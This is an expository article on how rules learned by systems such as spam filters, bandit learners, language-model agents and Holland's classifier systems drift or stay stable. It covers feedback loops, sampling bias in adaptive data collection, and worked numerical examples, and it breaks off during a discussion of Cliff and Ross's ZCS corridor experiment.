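# Whether the rules a learning system acquires stay stable or drift with experience

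## What it means for a learned rule to stay stable or drift

A learning system is anything that uses the results of past interactions with its surroundings to do better in future ones. This is roughly the definition in *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an encyclopedia article whose examples include a program that learned to play checkers and another that learned to filter out a mother's heartbeat to detect the weaker heartbeat of the fetus. Present-day examples include mail filters, software that forecasts where crimes will happen, and chat assistants that companies retrain on users' reactions. Many of these systems keep learning after they go into use, so the rules a system follows in its twentieth month may differ from those it learned in its first.

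Learned rules drift partly because the world changes, but the learner also contributes. It usually judges its rules by how they have worked so far, and its actions often affect what it experiences next. A rule can therefore shift, or the system can misjudge it, even when the world doesn't change.

A *rule* here is anything a system has learned that ties a kind of situation to a prediction or an action. It may be a readable line of text, or it may exist only in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a mail filter might learn the rule "messages mentioning an invoice are spam". A rule's *score* is the system's estimate, computed from its experience, of how well the rule works. If eight of the ten invoice messages so far were spam, the filter might give this rule a score of 0.80.

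*Drift* is a change in a rule, its score or the resulting behaviour that builds up with experience and that nobody decided on. An engineer deleting the invoice rule is therefore not drift. Drift can be for better or worse. If a rule stops working, for example, its score should fall. *Stable* means staying within stated limits as experience accumulates, so a claim of stability has to specify what will stay within which limits. "The filter is stable" is too vague to check, but somebody could check the claim that the invoice rule's score will stay between 0.75 and 0.85 over the next thousand messages.

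The experience a system learns from may or may not be under anyone's control. The developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, compute the scores of its rules from about a million real messages that some fifteen volunteers have sorted by hand, and then put the new scores to a vote. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, this takes so much labour that they seldom do it. A filter that learns from a working inbox, by contrast, learns from *uncontrolled data*, which is experience that arrives in use and that the developer has neither chosen nor checked.

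### Four ways the invoice rule's standing can change

The 1978 article divides a learning system into parts, which helps locate faults. One part acts, which in a mail filter means blocking or delivering a message. Another selects the experience to learn from. A "critic" judges the results against a standard that the designer has fixed from outside, and another part changes the rules accordingly. Nobody really designs the selecting part of a mail filter, because senders determine which messages arrive and the filter's verdicts determine which ones the user looks at.

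The simplest way for the rule to become unreliable is for the mail to change. If the owner of the inbox opens a small business, real invoices start to arrive, and a rule that was right eight times in ten is now mostly wrong. Spam changes too. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett examined an archive of spam from 2002 and found that words such as "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in a single week, when a get-rich-quick scam became popular. In April 2003 there was a brief flood of advertisements for playing cards depicting Iraq's most wanted men, and most of their vocabulary soon lost its predictive power. The proportion of spam also varies. Over one month of another researcher's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%.

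Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, though *changing world* is a plainer name, since the mail changes and the filter does not. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift on the Performance*, separate changes in P(x), how often each kind of message turns up, from changes in P(y|x), how likely a message of that kind is to be spam. If three times as many invoice messages arrive at the end of each quarter and eight in ten are still spam, only P(x) has changed and the rule works as well as before. The new business changes P(y|x), which breaks the rule. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of text-message spam, the baseline classifiers did far worse on the latest spam than on older spam.

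The filter itself causes some of this change. Fawcett notes that once filters scanned for "viagra", spammers began to write "v.ia.g.ra". Spammers who find their invoices blocked will likewise write "inv0ice". The rule will then match mostly honest businesses, so its success in blocking spam will lower its score. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data it next learns from.

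The score can also go wrong when the mail doesn't change, because users correct mistakes in their inbox but rarely open the spam folder. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses mail filtering as an example of a problem where the learner finds out the truth after only one of its two possible decisions, just as a taster must bite an apple to find out whether it is rotten. When a spam invoice gets through, the user complains and the invoice rule's score rises. Users usually don't know when the filter has blocked a genuine invoice, so nearly every correction pushes it towards blocking more. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) reports that this can badly impair simple learners that adjust only after a mistake.

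A spam filter can make many more mistakes when users correct only the mail it delivers. Suppose 10,000 invoice messages arrive, 100 from each of 100 senders, and at most one sender is genuine. If the user also corrected blocked mail, the filter could block everything by default and learn of a genuine sender after one mistake. Without those corrections, it can deliver one test message from every sender and let through up to 100 pieces of spam, or skip the tests and risk blocking all 100 messages from a real supplier. Either way, it risks about 100 mistakes, the square root of 10,000. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes on problems of this type grows with the square root of the number of rounds (here, messages). If instead every sender but one is genuine, the filter can deliver everything until the bad sender's first message arrives, and it makes only one mistake.

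Letting the learner choose the order in which it takes the messages does not remove the difficulty. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) classifies problems by how fast mistakes accumulate when the learner has this choice. By its criteria, when only one sender is genuine, mistakes still grow as the square root of the number of messages, up to logarithmic factors. Data like these are *choice-dependent*, meaning that their content depends on what the learner did earlier, and this is enough to bias the scores of a learner with only two options.

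How well a rule performs also depends on how success is measured. Suppose the invoice rule catches four spam messages for every genuine one it blocks. If blocking a genuine message counts the same as delivering a spam, the rule does more good than harm. If it counts as nine times worse, the same rule on the same mail does more harm than good. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* makes this comparison for a whole filter. The filter made a steady positive contribution at weights of 1 and 9, which represent arrangements with a safeguard, such as re-sending to a private address. It was not viable at a weight of 999, which represents deleting blocked mail outright. When a designer raises the weight, the change is deliberate, so it is not drift. But as Fawcett points out, only the person reading the mail knows how serious a mistake is, and this differs between users. A shared filter's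 standard of success can therefore shift gradually just because different people have started using it.

A rule's weight can also change because of the other rules around it. Many filters add up points from every rule that matches a message and block the message when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the invoice rule carries 5 points, enough to block a message by itself. The engineers then add a rule worth 2 points for links to newly registered websites, which most spam invoices contain. The invoice rule can now drop to 3 points, which spares the real invoices and still stops most of the spam. SpamAssassin's scores also measure what each rule adds to the rest. Apache's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that a learned rule for mail that is 99% likely to be spam can end up with fewer points than the one for 80%, because near-certain spam sets off many other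 rules. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call the general principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input shifts, the weights on all the others may shift with it.

### What can move while something else holds still

In a learning system, the inner encoding, the rule together with its score, and the outward behaviour can each stay stable or drift. The inner encoding is the text or numbers in which the system stores what it has learned. The outward behaviour here is which message ends up in which folder.

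In SpamAssassin, the score of a learned rule falls but the filter's behaviour stays the same, because the message's total is still high enough to mark it as spam. Behaviour can also change while a rule's score stays the same. Engineers often set the threshold by hand, and Sculley and colleagues warn that it may no longer be valid once the model updates on new data. The invoice rule may then carry the same points as before while the filter blocks a different share of the mail, because the points for other rules have changed. Retraining can also change the numbers inside a neural network without changing its decisions.

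A learned rule's behaviour can stay the same even when its inputs change. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) follows a classifier week by week over two years as it identifies internet-connected devices by their network traffic. Performance declined for some devices and recovered for others, and traffic could change without any loss as long as it stayed consistent with the boundaries the classifier had learned. Steady classifications are therefore only partly reassuring, because they don't show how close the traffic has come to a boundary.

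### Settling and adapting

How far a score moves depends on how the system updates it. A common method is the running average:

new score = old score + step size × (outcome − old score)

For the invoice rule the outcome is 1 if the message was spam and 0 if it was genuine. The bracket is the error in the old score, and the step size, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error each update removes. Assume for the moment that the user checks every message. Start from 0.80 with a step size of 0.1, and let the next three messages be spam, genuine and spam:

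- 0.80 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.82
- 0.82 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.82) = 0.738
- 0.738 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.738) = 0.7642

The genuine message moved the score about four times as far as the spam before it because it was more surprising. The latest outcome always has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. After 22 updates, the starting score of 0.80 has less than a tenth of the total weight.

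With a constant step size, the score never settles. Even if the share of invoice mail that is spam stays at exactly 80%, a score of 0.80 will move to 0.82 or 0.72 with the next message. In the long run, the score fluctuates around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

The alternative is a step size of 1/n for the nth message, which makes the score the plain average of all outcomes so far. If the 0.80 came from ten messages, the same three outcomes give 9/11, 9/12 and 10/13, or 0.818, 0.75 and 0.769. At first the score moves much as it does with a constant step, but by the thousandth message a single outcome can shift it by no more than 0.001. If the mail does not change, the score settles on the true share. A classical theorem gives two conditions for settling. The steps must add up to infinity, so that they can overcome any starting error, and their squares must have a finite sum,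 so that the noise dies away. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, but a constant step fails the second.

A settled rule becomes a disadvantage when the owner opens that business. Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 invoice messages, 80% of them spam, and spam then falls to 20% of new invoice messages.

| Step size | Typical wander before the change | Messages until the score falls to 0.5, on average |
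|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 69 |
| 1/n | 0.013 and shrinking | 1,000 |

*Models of Learning Systems* describes the same trade-off in general terms. A system that changes drastically after each example learns fast, but one wrong example may commit it to an assumption from which it cannot recover. A system that makes small changes is less affected by bad data but needs more examples. The article also lists, among the main concerns of pattern recognition, that a learner should "eventually settle on a stable set of rules".

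Fawcett suggests that a spam filter track the proportion of spam with a decayed average of recent values, because no fixed figure will be correct. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, by Sutton, Koop and Silver, shows that even when the problem is fixed, a learner that keeps tracking can do better than any that converges, first in a small constructed example and then in a program for the board game Go. Mail filtering may help explain how this is possible. If genuine invoices cluster at the end of every month, the yearly pattern stays the same, but a score that follows the calendar will beat one that has settled on the annual average.

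All of this assumed that the system receives outcomes. If nobody opens the spam folder, a score that updates only on checked messages stays at 0.80 after the change of business, whatever the step size, so it is stable but wrong. The result is worse if the developers count silence as agreement. Every blocked message then enters as a 1, and at a step size of 0.1, twenty unexamined messages raise the score from 0.80 to about 0.98, whatever they contained. Automatic alarms are little help here. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) surveys a broad range of drift detectors, but detectors of this type rely on the learner's own performance, which they cannot measure without true answers.

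### Questions to ask of any case

A claim that a system's rules have shifted or stayed the same is hard to judge without a few more facts. One is whether the change was in the encoding, the rule or its score, the behaviour, or only the world. Another is whether the learner could have seen its error, or whether its own earlier choices kept the evidence away. It also matters whether the change levelled off or continued for as long as data came in, and what corrected it, if anything did.

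For the mail filter, the last question can be answered with fairly little inconvenience to the user. Sculley and colleagues mention that adding some randomness, or isolating part of the data from the model, can weaken a model's influence over its own training data. A filter could deliver, at random, one in fifty of the invoice messages it would otherwise block. As long as the rule is still right eight times in ten, the user would receive four spam messages for every genuine invoice recovered this way.

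## A learner choosing between two options

A mail filter has thousands of rules, and senders keep changing their habits, so it is hard to tell how much of its error comes from its own choices. This is easier to see in a learner with only two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The learner sees only the outcome of the option it tries, and it scores each option by the simple average of that option's outcomes so far. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Because the probabilities never change, if the scores are wrong on average, the cause must be the way the learner collects its experience.

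### The hot stove effect

Suppose an option gives a reward half the time but does badly in its first few trials. The learner underestimates it and switches to the other option, so no further trials correct the estimate. If the option does well at first, the learner keeps choosing it, and the extra trials bring the estimate down to the right value. Underestimates are therefore more likely to persist than overestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

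Denrell and March argue that anyone who repeats what has worked will end up biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even without any dislike of risk. They offer this as an alternative to explaining people's caution by temperament. The bias shrinks if the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory, but such a learner is also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page that summarises the evidence in people, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the theory, though managers may also learn something true about debt from a bankruptcy.

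A learner can come to undervalue an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that samples payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A learner that starts with an average of +1 will end, on average, at 2/12, or about 0.17, while one that starts at −1 will end at −2/3. The two starts are equally likely, but the low one is corrected much less. Across all possible starts, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners finish with an average below the true value of zero. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so risky options are undervalued most. It also appears if the learner uses a running average with a constant step size.

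More careful statistics help only partly. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution for an option's value, and a small sample moves its estimate less than a large one. Denrell proves that such learners are right on average if their starting distribution is correct. But when payoffs and starting beliefs both follow bell curves, more than half of the learners still end up with an estimate below the average. A learner whose estimate drops early tries the option few more times, so the estimate seldom recovers, whereas a learner whose estimate rises tries it many more times, and the estimate often falls again. The few estimates that stay high are far enough above the average to balance the rest.

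### Three trials, worked by hand

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Option 1 gives a reward with probability m1 and option 2 with probability m2. The learner tries each option once, then retries the one with the higher score, or option 1 if they tie. If m1 and m2 are both 0.5, the first two trials have four equally likely results. The scores below are averages over the two possible outcomes of the third trial.

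| Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Third trial goes to | Final score of option 1 | Final score of option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | option 1 (tie) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | option 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | option 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | option 1 (tie) | 0.75 | 1 |
| | | **Average** | **0.4375** | **0.4375** |

Both options pay half the time, and both scores come out at 0.4375.

The general formula takes only a little more work. If option 1 always got a second trial, its score would be right on average. It misses that trial only when it pays 0 and option 2 pays 1, which has probability (1 − m1) × m2. The missing trial would have raised its score from 0 to m1/2 on average, so

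bias of score 1 = −½ × m1(1 − m1) × m2

Option 2 gets a second trial only in that same case, when its score is 1 and can only fall. It falls by (1 − m2)/2 on average, which gives a bias of −½ × m2(1 − m2) × (1 − m1). Both scores are too low on average because the learner sometimes doesn't retry option 1 after a bad first trial, and retries option 2 only after a good one. The two biases can differ a lot in size: if both options pay 90% of the time, score 1 is too low by 0.0405 on average and score 2 by 0.0045.

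Each trial is fair. Across the four rows of the table, option 1 gets seven trials and an average of 3.5 successes, which is exactly half. The error arises when each learner divides its successes by its own number of trials, because learners with bad results have fewer trials but their scores count as much as the others'.

A learner that keeps choosing the option with the higher score is called greedy, and it can get stuck on the worse option permanently. Suppose option 1 succeeds 60% of the time and option 2 succeeds 50% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If option 1 fails on its first try and option 2 succeeds, option 1 has a score of 0. Option 2's score is an average that includes a success, so it always stays above 0, and the learner never tries option 1 again. This happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs. The learner's behaviour and its score for option 1 are then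 stable, but that score is 0.6 too low.

### Why every option's score comes out low

Nie and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of options and any payoffs that have a finite average, provided the learner meets two conditions. The first, Exploit, is that a better record never makes the learner pass over an option it would otherwise have tried, all else being equal. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the learner passes over an option, that option's record doesn't affect which other option it picks. With only two options, Exploit is enough. Under these conditions, the expected score of every option at any time fixed in advance is at or below its true value. It equals the true value only if the number of times the learner tries the option doesn't depend on how the option has performed.

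The proof holds everything fixed except one option's outcomes, including what the other options would pay and any random numbers the learner would draw, so the number of trials the option gets depends only on its own outcomes. If the allocation scheme that gives this option the highest possible expected score gives some histories more trials than others, then two histories must be identical up to some point, where one has a lower outcome and the other a higher one, and end with different numbers of trials. By Exploit, the history with the lower outcome can't have more trials.

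So the less lucky history has fewer trials, and either its average is below the true value, or the luckier history's average is above it, or both. In the first case, giving the less lucky history more trials would pull its average up. In the second, giving the luckier history fewer trials would keep its average from falling. Either change would raise the expected score, which contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest possible. The best scheme must therefore give every history the same number of trials, and a plain average is then exactly right. A learner that reacts to its results can only score lower.

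In simulations, Nie and colleagues compared a greedy learner with one that picks an option at random in 10% of rounds. The two options' payoffs followed bell curves with true averages of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 trials, the bias was −0.32 for the greedy learner and −0.25 for the exploring one, about as large as the difference between the options' true averages. After 1,000 trials, the greedy learner's bias was still −0.2. The exploring learner's bias was essentially zero in long runs. After 100 trials, both scores were too low in 39% of greedy runs and 29% of exploring runs. With a fixed number of trials for each option, the figure would be 25%.

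### Stopping and reporting push scores up

The theorem applies to an option and a time that are both chosen in advance, but people often stop when the results look good and then quote the winner's score. For this reason, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners. They separate the effect of favouring promising options, which pushes scores down, from the effects of stopping on good results and picking out the best-looking option, which both push scores up.

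A single option that gives a reward half the time shows the effect of stopping. If an experimenter tries it until the first reward and then stops, the observed reward rate is 1 if the reward came on the first trial, 1/2 if on the second, 1/3 if on the third, and so on. On average, the observed rate is about 0.69, higher than the true rate of 0.5.

The effect of picking a winner already appears in the three-trial example. Suppose the learner reports only the higher of its two final scores. In the four rows of the table, the reported score averages 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, or 0.6875 overall, while the lower score averages 0.1875. The same learner and trials gave an average of 0.4375 for each option, and the true value is still 0.5. On average, the learner therefore overestimates the option it would recommend and underestimates the one it would drop by even more.

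For an option named in advance, Shin and colleagues derive a formula that covers both directions:

bias = −(covariance of the score and the number of trials) ÷ (expected number of trials)

When the learner favours promising options, high scores tend to go with many trials, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. When an experimenter stops at the first success, high scores go with few trials, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

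The influences can also act together, as in lil' UCB, a procedure for finding the best of several options. It favours promising and little-tried options, stops once the trials of one option outnumber those of all the others combined by a set factor, and reports that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported score is too high on average, whatever the payoffs and however many options there are, so anyone who uses the winner should expect it to do worse than its record. Shin and colleagues leave open whether other procedures for finding the best option have the same upward bias. To tell whether a score is too high or too low, a developer needs to know not only that a system chose its own data but also who stopped the trials, when, and how they chose which score to report.

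### What it costs to correct a score

One remedy is to score an option on trials that played no part in choosing it. Each time the learner picks an option, it takes two outcomes, uses one to guide later choices and sets the other aside. The average of the held-out outcomes is unbiased, but half of the trials no longer help to estimate the option's value. In short simulations by Nie and colleagues with the same total number of trials, the held-out score had a mean squared error (average squared distance from the true value) 1% to 35% larger than the ordinary biased score. After 1,000 greedy trials, its error was only 5% to 10% smaller. If the learner drops an option after choosing it once, the option has only one held-out outcome, which is unbiased but still a poor estimate of its value.

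Deliberate exploration keeps the learner from neglecting either option. If the learner picks at random in 10% of rounds, each of the two options gets at least 5% of the trials, or about 50 in 1,000 rounds. If one option is worse by 0.25 per trial, exploring lowers the total payoff by about 12.5 every 1,000 rounds for as long as it continues.

A learner can explore less wastefully by adding a bonus to the score of any option it has seldom tried. The usual formula, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds the square root of (ln t)/n, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times that option has been tried. Suppose that after 44 rounds one option has given a reward in 24 of 40 trials and another in 1 of 4. The bonus raises their scores from 0.60 and 0.25 to 0.91 and 1.22, so the learner goes back to the second option. Both ways of exploring still satisfy Nie and colleagues' conditions.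 They reduce the downward bias as trials accumulate, but they don't remove it at any given moment.

A third remedy, inverse-probability weighting, corrects the scores afterwards. It divides each outcome by the probability that the learner would try that option at that moment, so an unlikely trial counts for more. If the learner in the three-trial example gives the third trial to the other option one time in ten, the weighted score of option 1 is the average of its first outcome and a second number. That number is option 1's outcome in the third trial divided by its probability of being chosen then, or 0 if the learner tried option 2.

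In the row where option 1 pays 0 and option 2 pays 1, the probability of returning to option 1 is now 0.1. Nine learners in ten don't return, and their weighted score is 0. Half of those that return see another 0. The other half see a 1, which counts as 10, so their weighted score is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. One learner in twenty therefore scores 5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.25. The four rows now average 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, and the overall average is 0.5, the correct value.

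Weighting gives the right answer on average, but individual scores can be far off, like the score of 5 for an option that never pays more than 1. In the simulations with 10% exploration, the mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the ordinary score. Nie and colleagues' own method finds the true payoffs that would best explain both the outcomes and the learner's sequence of choices. With the same exploring learner, it removed more than 90% of the bias and reduced the error by 6% to 48%. However, it requires exact knowledge of how the learner chooses, and some extra randomness in the choices.

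Weighting can't help if the probability of returning is zero. In the row where option 1 starts badly, no learner ever tries it again, so there is no outcome to weight. The 0.25 disappears, and the overall average is back at 0.4375. No other formula could recover it, because after that single early failure the records would look the same whether option 1 succeeded 10% of the time or 90%. UCB has a similar problem, because in any given round it chooses each option with probability one or zero.

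The mail filter that delivers one in fifty of the invoices it would otherwise block can use weighting, counting each delivered invoice fifty times. A filter that blocks all of them has nothing to weight, and a police force has the same problem if it counts only the crimes its own patrols record as evidence.

### Language models as the learner

Researchers have also given this problem to language models, whose weights stay fixed during the experiments. The prompt lists past trials, and the model names the option to try next. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the plainest prompt, the model permanently stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of runs, much like a greedy learner. The only prompt that worked well hinted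 at exploring, gave the average reward for each button and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Some later models still settle on one option early. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked models to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt listed each helper's record and included a note that a helper with few attempts might deserve more. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one helper within the first few rounds, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others.

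In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 with 200 runs of 100 trials for each setting. When both options gave a reward 25% of the time and the models' answers were least random, the models chose the same option in 80 or more of the 100 trials in at least 90% of runs. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models, again with their least random answers, chose the better option at least 95% of the time. However, they almost always tried the better option first, which made the task easier.

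Wang and colleagues' models neglected one option because they stuck with their early choice of the other. This differs somewhat from the hot stove effect, in which a bad outcome drives the learner away from an option. In the equal-odds test, when their answers were least random, the models switched after only 3% to 9% of their failures. The consequence is similar, since the record of an untried option can't improve. But these experiments measured choices, so they don't show that the models would have underestimated the neglected option if asked.

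Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash reacted strongly to the latest outcome. On average, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the option that had paid best in the previous round, compared with 67% for people. However, the models also saw what the other option would have paid, so they kept getting evidence about an option even if they avoided it after a bad start. The test therefore can't show a hot stove effect.

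Models that reason at length before answering do better at some of this. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), reasoning raised directed exploration (trying an option because little is known about it) to human levels when the odds were fixed, but not when they changed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that reasoning models choose fairly rationally among risky options whether they read a description or a history of outcomes. This suggests they use evidence well, but leaves open whether they would have gathered it. Harris and Slivkins tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2026), and reasoning models showed the most promise at exploiting what was already known.

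Reasoning models also write about exploring more than they explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploration, but the strength of the intention expressed in a trace did not correlate with how new or rare the model's choices were. The correlation became positive once the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

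Choi and colleagues saw a similar benefit from outside calculation when they tested Qwen with two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. With the ordinary prompt, the model chose the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. That share fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. The model was small and the task simple, but an agent that keeps notes on which methods have worked for it could have the same difficulty.

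## Holland's classifier systems, which scored their own rules

In the two-option problem, a score goes wrong because the learner stops collecting evidence about an option it has dropped. But a score can also mislead when the learner has plenty of evidence and the average is exactly right. This is easy to see in classifier systems, because their rules and scores are explicit. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, introduced these systems in the 1970s. They store what they learn as if-then rules and use experience to compute a score for each rule, called its strength.

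The "if" part of a rule is a short string with one position for each feature of the situation. A 1 means the feature must be present, a 0 means it must be absent, and a # means it doesn't matter, so the condition 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. The system starts with random rules. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies strong rules, recombines and slightly alters the copies, and deletes weak rules to make room. Strength therefore affects both which rule acts now and which rules the system has later.

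### Bids and the bucket brigade

Several rules usually match the same situation, and they compete by bidding. As Holland explains in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, the size of a bid is

bid = c × specificity × strength

where c is a small constant such as 1/8 and specificity is the number of positions that are not #. The highest bidders act, and each of them loses the amount of its bid. A rule's action can include a message that other rules' conditions match, and a winning rule's bid goes to the rules whose messages helped trigger it. When a reward arrives from outside, the rules active at that moment share it. Holland likens each rule to a "middleman", which survives only if it earns at least as much from its customers as it pays its suppliers.

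Holland's classifier systems give early steps credit for a later success. Suppose three rules act in a fixed order, and the third earns a reward of 1,000. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength.

| | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,090 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 199 | 1,981 |
| After run 3 | 110 | 377 | 2,783 |

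The first rule gains nothing until the third run. Credit takes about n runs to move back n steps. Holland's remedy is a general rule that stays active throughout an activity, such as "going home". It receives the reward at the end, so it can pass credit to the rule that started the activity the next time that rule acts.

The scheme also removes some bad rules by itself. A rule might send the message that triggers a rewarded rule without setting up the conditions that rule needs to act. Because the rewarded rule also checks the environment, it often fails to act, and the first rule loses the strength it bid and gets nothing back. The first rule's strength falls until it can no longer compete.

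For a rule that earns its rewards directly, the bid behaves like the invoice rule's score. After each use, the strength falls by the bid and rises by the payoff. Multiplying both sides by c × specificity gives

new bid = old bid + (c × specificity) × (payoff − old bid)

This is the running average again, with c × specificity as the step size, so the bid tends towards the rule's average payoff. Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, describes the same steady state for rules that ignore risk.

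Holland expected specific rules to outbid general ones. A general rule that is often wrong could then serve as a default, because a more specific exception would win wherever the default failed and so protect it from losses. An exception does bid more than a default of equal strength, but in the long run both bids approach the average payoffs and the advantage disappears. Smith argues that indifference to risk makes these hierarchies of defaults and exceptions unstable.

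### A rule that is strong for the wrong reason

Suppose two situations, A (coded 11) and B (coded 10), are equally common. The general rule "if 1#, go left" earns 1,000 in A and 0 in B. The specialist rule "if 10, go right" earns 300 in B. For simplicity, each rule's strength is its average payoff, and the stronger rule always acts.

The general rule averages 500, so the system chooses it over the specialist in B, even though the general rule earns nothing there. The system therefore collects 1,000 for each pair of cases instead of a possible 1,300. The genetic algorithm worsens the problem by copying the general rule more often than the specialist. Researchers call this kind of general rule a strong overgeneral.

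More exploration wouldn't help here, although it did with two options. Even after a thousand trials, the specialist's strength would still be 300, which is correct. The general rule's strength of 500 is also correct as an average over A and B, but the system uses it to decide what to do in B, where the rule is worth nothing.

Now let A fall to 20% of cases. If the general rule kept acting everywhere, its average would fall towards 200. With a step size of 0.1 and cases arriving in the order B, B, B, B, A, its strength goes

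500 → 450 → 405 → 365 → 328 → 395 → 356 → 320 → 288

The general rule's strength is now below 300, so the specialist takes the next B. Then A comes up, and only the general rule matches. It earns 1,000, which raises its strength to 359, and it wins B again. Two more failures lower its strength to 291, and the specialist takes over again. From then on the pattern repeats every five cases. The general rule gets A right and fails on two Bs, and the specialist handles the other two. Over each cycle, the general rule's strength goes from about 299 to 369, 332 and back to 299.

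The mix of cases changed only once, and the rule's text and the payoffs stayed the same, but the system keeps switching its response to B. Its own choices keep the cycle going. When the general rule stops acting in B, failures there no longer lower its strength, so its strength rises and it starts acting in B again.

A smaller step size makes the swings smaller but doesn't end them. Near a strength of 300, each A raises the general rule's strength in proportion to 700 (1,000 − 300), and each B in which the rule acts lowers it in proportion to 300. When A makes up 20% of cases, these changes balance if the rule acts in about 58% of the Bs, which is (0.2 × 700) ÷ (0.8 × 300). If the step size is small, the same calculation gives the long-run share for other mixes of A and B.

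| Share of cases that are A | General rule's strength | Share of Bs it takes, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | settles at 500 | 100% |
| 20% | hovers around 300 | 58% |
| 10% | hovers around 300 | 26% |
| 5% | hovers around 300 | 12% |

With a step size of 1/n, the strength settles at 300, but the rule keeps switching between winning and losing the B cases for as long as cases arrive. Many classifier systems instead pick rules at random, with probability proportional to strength. This replaces the switching with a steady mixture, in which the general rule's strength fluctuates around 325 and the rule takes about 52% of the Bs. The system therefore still goes the wrong way in about half of them.

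### Why uneven payoffs matter

The general rule can beat the specialist only because a correct move earns a larger reward in A than in B. If that reward were 300 in both, the general rule could never score above 300, and every mistake in B would lower its score. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, shows that strong overgenerals depend on such biases in the rewards. He had set out the minimal conditions for them in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (2001), where he called them the "Achilles' heel" of systems that rank rules by strength.

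In a task with a single step, a designer could avoid the problem by giving the same reward for every correct answer. This is hard in a task with several steps because most systems discount delayed rewards, so a correct move next to the goal is worth more than an equally correct move ten steps away. Kovacs notes that all but trivial tasks of this type have highly biased values. A maze with one reward at the end therefore creates the conditions for strong overgenerals, even if its designer did not intend to favour any move.

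### Breakdowns in a corridor

Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, found such rules in ZCS, a simplified classifier system that Stewart Wilson had published the year before. It had room for 400 rules and controlled a simulated animal on a grid. The animal could see the eight squares around it and move to any of them, and it earned a reward of 1,000 when it reached food. On simple maps the system learned short routes quickly, but on harder maps its performance would suddenly collapse after long periods of success.

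Cliff and Ross first suspected that the cause was the extra memory they had given the system, or bad moves that had paid off by luck. To test this, they removed the memory and built a winding corridor with food at one end. Every square looked different, and only one move from each square led towards the food, so no bad move could pay off by luck. They varied the length of the corridor and ran the system ten times for 10,000 trials at each length, starting each trial from a random square.

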